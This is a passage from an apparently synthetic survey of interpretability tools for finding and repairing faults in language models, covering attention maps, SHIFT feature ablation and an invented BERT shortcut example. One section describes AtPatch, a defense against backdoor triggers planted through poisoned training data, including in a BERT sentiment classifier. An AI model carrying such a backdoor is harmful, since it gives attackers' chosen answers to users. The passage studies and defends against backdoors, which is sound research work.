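| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
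| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful to a different model, so they aren't arbitrary. The imitator's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets. For diabetes, the comparison is a little unfair, because the imitator's F1 score at that setting was only 0.690, against 0.775 for the original. This test shows that the original model attends to informative words, but not that its answer depends on them.

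The disagreement is partly about what people want from an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A system trained to write explanations like those of human annotators could produce very plausible ones that aren't faithful at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can offer plausible explanations, but that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious. Debugging requires faithfulness, since a convincing but wrong explanation would lead an engineer to repair the wrong part.

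### Does this apply to transformers?

All three studies examine models, most of them recurrent, whose one final attention layer produces a single map per text. BERT has 144 maps, and its residual stream carries information past every head, so a single weight probably has even less control over the answer. Serrano and Smith caution that multi-head attention may behave differently, so their figures shouldn't be applied to BERT.

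The problem of mixed vectors also applies here. In the later layers of Abnar and Zuidema's small transformer, raw attention was a poor guide to which words mattered. Mondal and Jagtap note that people still widely use attention maps for debugging despite such results.

An attention map can fail to reveal a fault because it looks almost the same when the model fails as when it succeeds. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model that sometimes uses a word after being told not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, "Do not" received 0.6% of the attention whether the model failed or succeeded, and the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% in failures and 1.2% in successes. These figures are averages over heads, so a few heads could still behave differently when the model fails. Ablating heads one at a time would be a better way to look for them.

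### From a biased pronoun to a test

Vig's two papers on BertViz describe a gender bias that is visible in an attention picture. GPT-2 small continued "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" as if "She" were the nurse. With "He" in place of "She", it continued as if "He" were the doctor. In one head that seems to link pronouns to people, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* suggests finding the neurons that encode gender in this head and editing them to control the bias.

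Neither paper disables the head, so the picture doesn't establish that the head causes the biased continuations. Later interventions by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that a few heads are responsible for much of the bias, though the head in the picture may not be one of them.

### Correcting attention while the model runs

*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses attention maps to repair two kinds of fault. One is a backdoor, where an attacker alters the training data so that a small pattern, the trigger, makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The other is unfairness, which the paper defines as a prediction that changes when only a protected attribute, such as race or age, changes.

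Their idea is that a faulty model gives too much attention to the trigger or the protected attribute, creating a strong vertical stripe in the attention map. They first tested this on 100 images of digits with a trigger that fooled a vision transformer. The trigger's column had an average attention weight of 0.71. Zeroing that column left 3 of the 100 attacks successful, while zeroing any other column left 99.3 successful on average. The comparison with other columns makes this much stronger evidence than the stripe alone.

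AtPatch works in three steps:

1. It collects pairs of normal and faulty inputs. If the trigger is unknown, it searches for the smallest pattern that reliably pushes the model towards one answer. For unfairness, it changes a protected attribute and keeps the examples where the prediction changes.
2. It trains a small network, the detector, to recognise faulty columns in attention maps averaged over all heads in a layer.
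3. While the model runs, it replaces each flagged column with that column's average over clean inputs, and rescales the rest.

For a flagged column $k$ with clean average $Q_{ik}$ in row $i$, the new weights are

$$A'_{ik}=Q_{ik},\qquad A'_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\frac{1-Q_{ik}}{1-A_{ik}}\quad\text{for } j\neq k.$$

If a trigger's weight of 0.71 is replaced with the clean average of 0.05, the other weights in the row grow by a factor of 0.95/0.29, or about 3.3. This is a mean ablation of one column, applied only when the detector raises an alarm.

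The table gives averages over nine combinations of image dataset and backdoor attack. The other three methods prune, isolate or adjust neurons.

| Method | Successful attacks | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | 88.92% |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.28% | 75.41% |
| CARE | 7.62% | 68.58% |
| IDNN | 9.50% | 73.14% |
| AtPatch | 0.46% | 88.85% |

On data about people, AtPatch reduced the share of unfair predictions from 9.93% to 0.04%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The best alternative left 2.03%. In a BERT-based sentiment classifier with a backdoor, AtPatch reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 97.90% to 0.70%. The detector is essential. In one test with a faint trigger, 89.3% of attacks still succeeded when random columns were replaced, compared with 0.9% for AtPatch.

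These results are impressive for faults that come from one identifiable token. But the detector needs labelled examples of the fault and must be retrained for each new kind of trigger. AtPatch also doesn't show which head is responsible, because it averages over heads. The unfairness measure would miss a model that infers gender from someone's occupation, because that model's predictions don't change when only the stated gender does.

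### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used learned features to repair a classifier meant to identify a person's profession from a short biography in the Bias in Bios dataset. If most nurses in the training data are women and most professors are men, a classifier can learn to recognise gender instead of profession.

The SHIFT method ranks learned features by their effect on the classifier. A person then looks at the text that activates each important feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. Some features were active on medical or academic terms, and others on "he" or on female names. Ablating the irrelevant features leaves a classifier that should rely more on the profession. A variant then retrains the final classifier.

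They couldn't do the same with neurons and hidden dimensions, because they couldn't tell from the activating text what those units represented. For comparison, they instead used a balanced dataset to identify the units that increased reliance on gender, and removed those. This gives the neurons and hidden dimensions an unfair advantage, because SHIFT doesn't need balanced data to choose what to remove. SHIFT is appealing in practice for the same reason, since anyone with enough balanced biographies could train a new classifier on them.

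*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the selection and scores the repair as

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{biased}}},$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on balanced data and the oracle is a classifier trained without the bias. If the biased classifier gets 60%, the oracle 90% and the repaired classifier 84%, the score is 0.8. This is a better measure than how little the classifier now responds to gender, because a classifier that guesses at random doesn't respond to gender either.

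*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reran the repair and also found that it reduced reliance on gender, with feature ablation contributing the most. But it chose the features using balanced data, so it doesn't test whether people can choose them well. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a variant that takes less time than SHIFT and removes fewer features.

### Can people judge the features reliably?

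A repair like SHIFT depends on someone knowing what each feature means. Because a model can have thousands of features, researchers often use language models to write the descriptions. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool for checking these descriptions. Three interpretability researchers each used it for about two hours on 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. Each researcher assigned a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

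By these judgements, only 45–51% of the features had a good description, and 43–46% had no coherent pattern to describe. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The descriptions looked fine until a researcher compared them. Someone who wanted to remove all the "sta" words but removed only the first feature would have missed "state".

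The extended judgements are much less reliable than those made by hand. Kim and colleagues compared both with reference labels using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories. Labels made by hand scored 0.60–0.65, and extended labels scored 0.23–0.29. These scores are only a rough guide, because the reference labels came from one of the tool's designers, who consulted a language model, and the features were often difficult. One researcher read the automatic descriptions before the examples and later had to reverse three decisions, so it is sensible to look at the examples first.

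Kim and colleagues chose case studies over a controlled user study, and the task was to find bad descriptions rather than faults in the model. Twenty researchers saw a demonstration of T3-Vis and commented on the tool. Neither evaluation measured whether such tools help people find a model's faults faster or more reliably.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a copy of BERT-base judges whether one sentence follows from another, and answers "entails" whenever they share most of their words. It therefore accepts that "The cat chased the dog" follows from "The dog chased the cat". Its developers write three sets of 500 pairs: pairs with shared words where the second sentence doesn't follow, pairs with shared words where it does, and pairs without shared words, half of which are entailments.

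The developers start with the attention maps. BertViz can filter the view to attention from the first sentence to the second, which makes lines between copies of a word easy to spot. To avoid relying on a few pictures, they also measure how much attention each head gives to such copies across many sentence pairs. Six heads stand out, much like the two word-matching heads that Kovaleva and colleagues found. The developers also ablate all 144 heads one at a time, in case an important head has an unremarkable map. At the speed Michel and colleagues measured, this takes about half an hour.

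They use mean ablation, averaging over pairs both with and without shared words so that the average doesn't indicate a match. They choose the heads using half of each set and measure accuracy on the other half. As controls, they remove other heads from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Shared words, doesn't follow | Shared words, follows | No shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 97% | 71% |
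| Strongest suspect | 17% | 96% | 71% |
| One control head (range) | 9–18% | 95–97% | 70–72% |
| All six suspects | 58% | 81% | 70% |
| Six control heads (range) | 10–21% | 92–97% | 67–72% |

Removing only the most strongly suspected attention head has no more effect than removing some of the control heads, so developers who stopped there would wrongly rule it out. Removing all six suspected heads together raises accuracy on the misleading pairs by 46 points, far more than removing any control group does. This suggests that the heads can replace one another.

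The second column helps check whether the model is just predicting "doesn't follow" more often. That would also raise accuracy on the misleading pairs, but would lower it about as much on the genuine entailments. The model gains 46 points on the misleading pairs and loses 16 on the genuine entailments, so it has become better at telling the two apart. Accuracy on pairs without shared words hardly changes, as expected if these heads mainly match words.

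The developers then check for damage on an ordinary test set. Removing the heads lowers accuracy from 84% to 79%, while removing any of the control groups leaves it at 82% or higher. The new errors mostly involve names and dates. For example, the model no longer detects that "1990" in one sentence has become "1991" in the other. Matching words is a legitimate part of the task, so removing these heads is too crude a repair.

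The developers now need to examine units smaller than a whole head. If the heads serve several functions, splitting their outputs into coordinates or learned features may separate the harmful part from the comparison of names and dates. But the heads may be working properly, and the fault may be in later feed-forward neurons that turn "many words match" into "entails". Gradients can shortlist these neurons for exact testing. If a learned feature is active whenever the second sentence repeats the first, removing it would be like removing the gender features from the biography classifier. AtPatch is less suitable because the suspicious attention is spread over every repeated word and looks the same when the match is legitimate.

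Retraining the model on pairs like the one about the dog and the cat may still be the simplest repair. The developers can then write new misleading pairs and repeat the joint ablation. If removing word-matching heads still raises accuracy on those pairs, the model has probably kept the shortcut and only learned exceptions to it.
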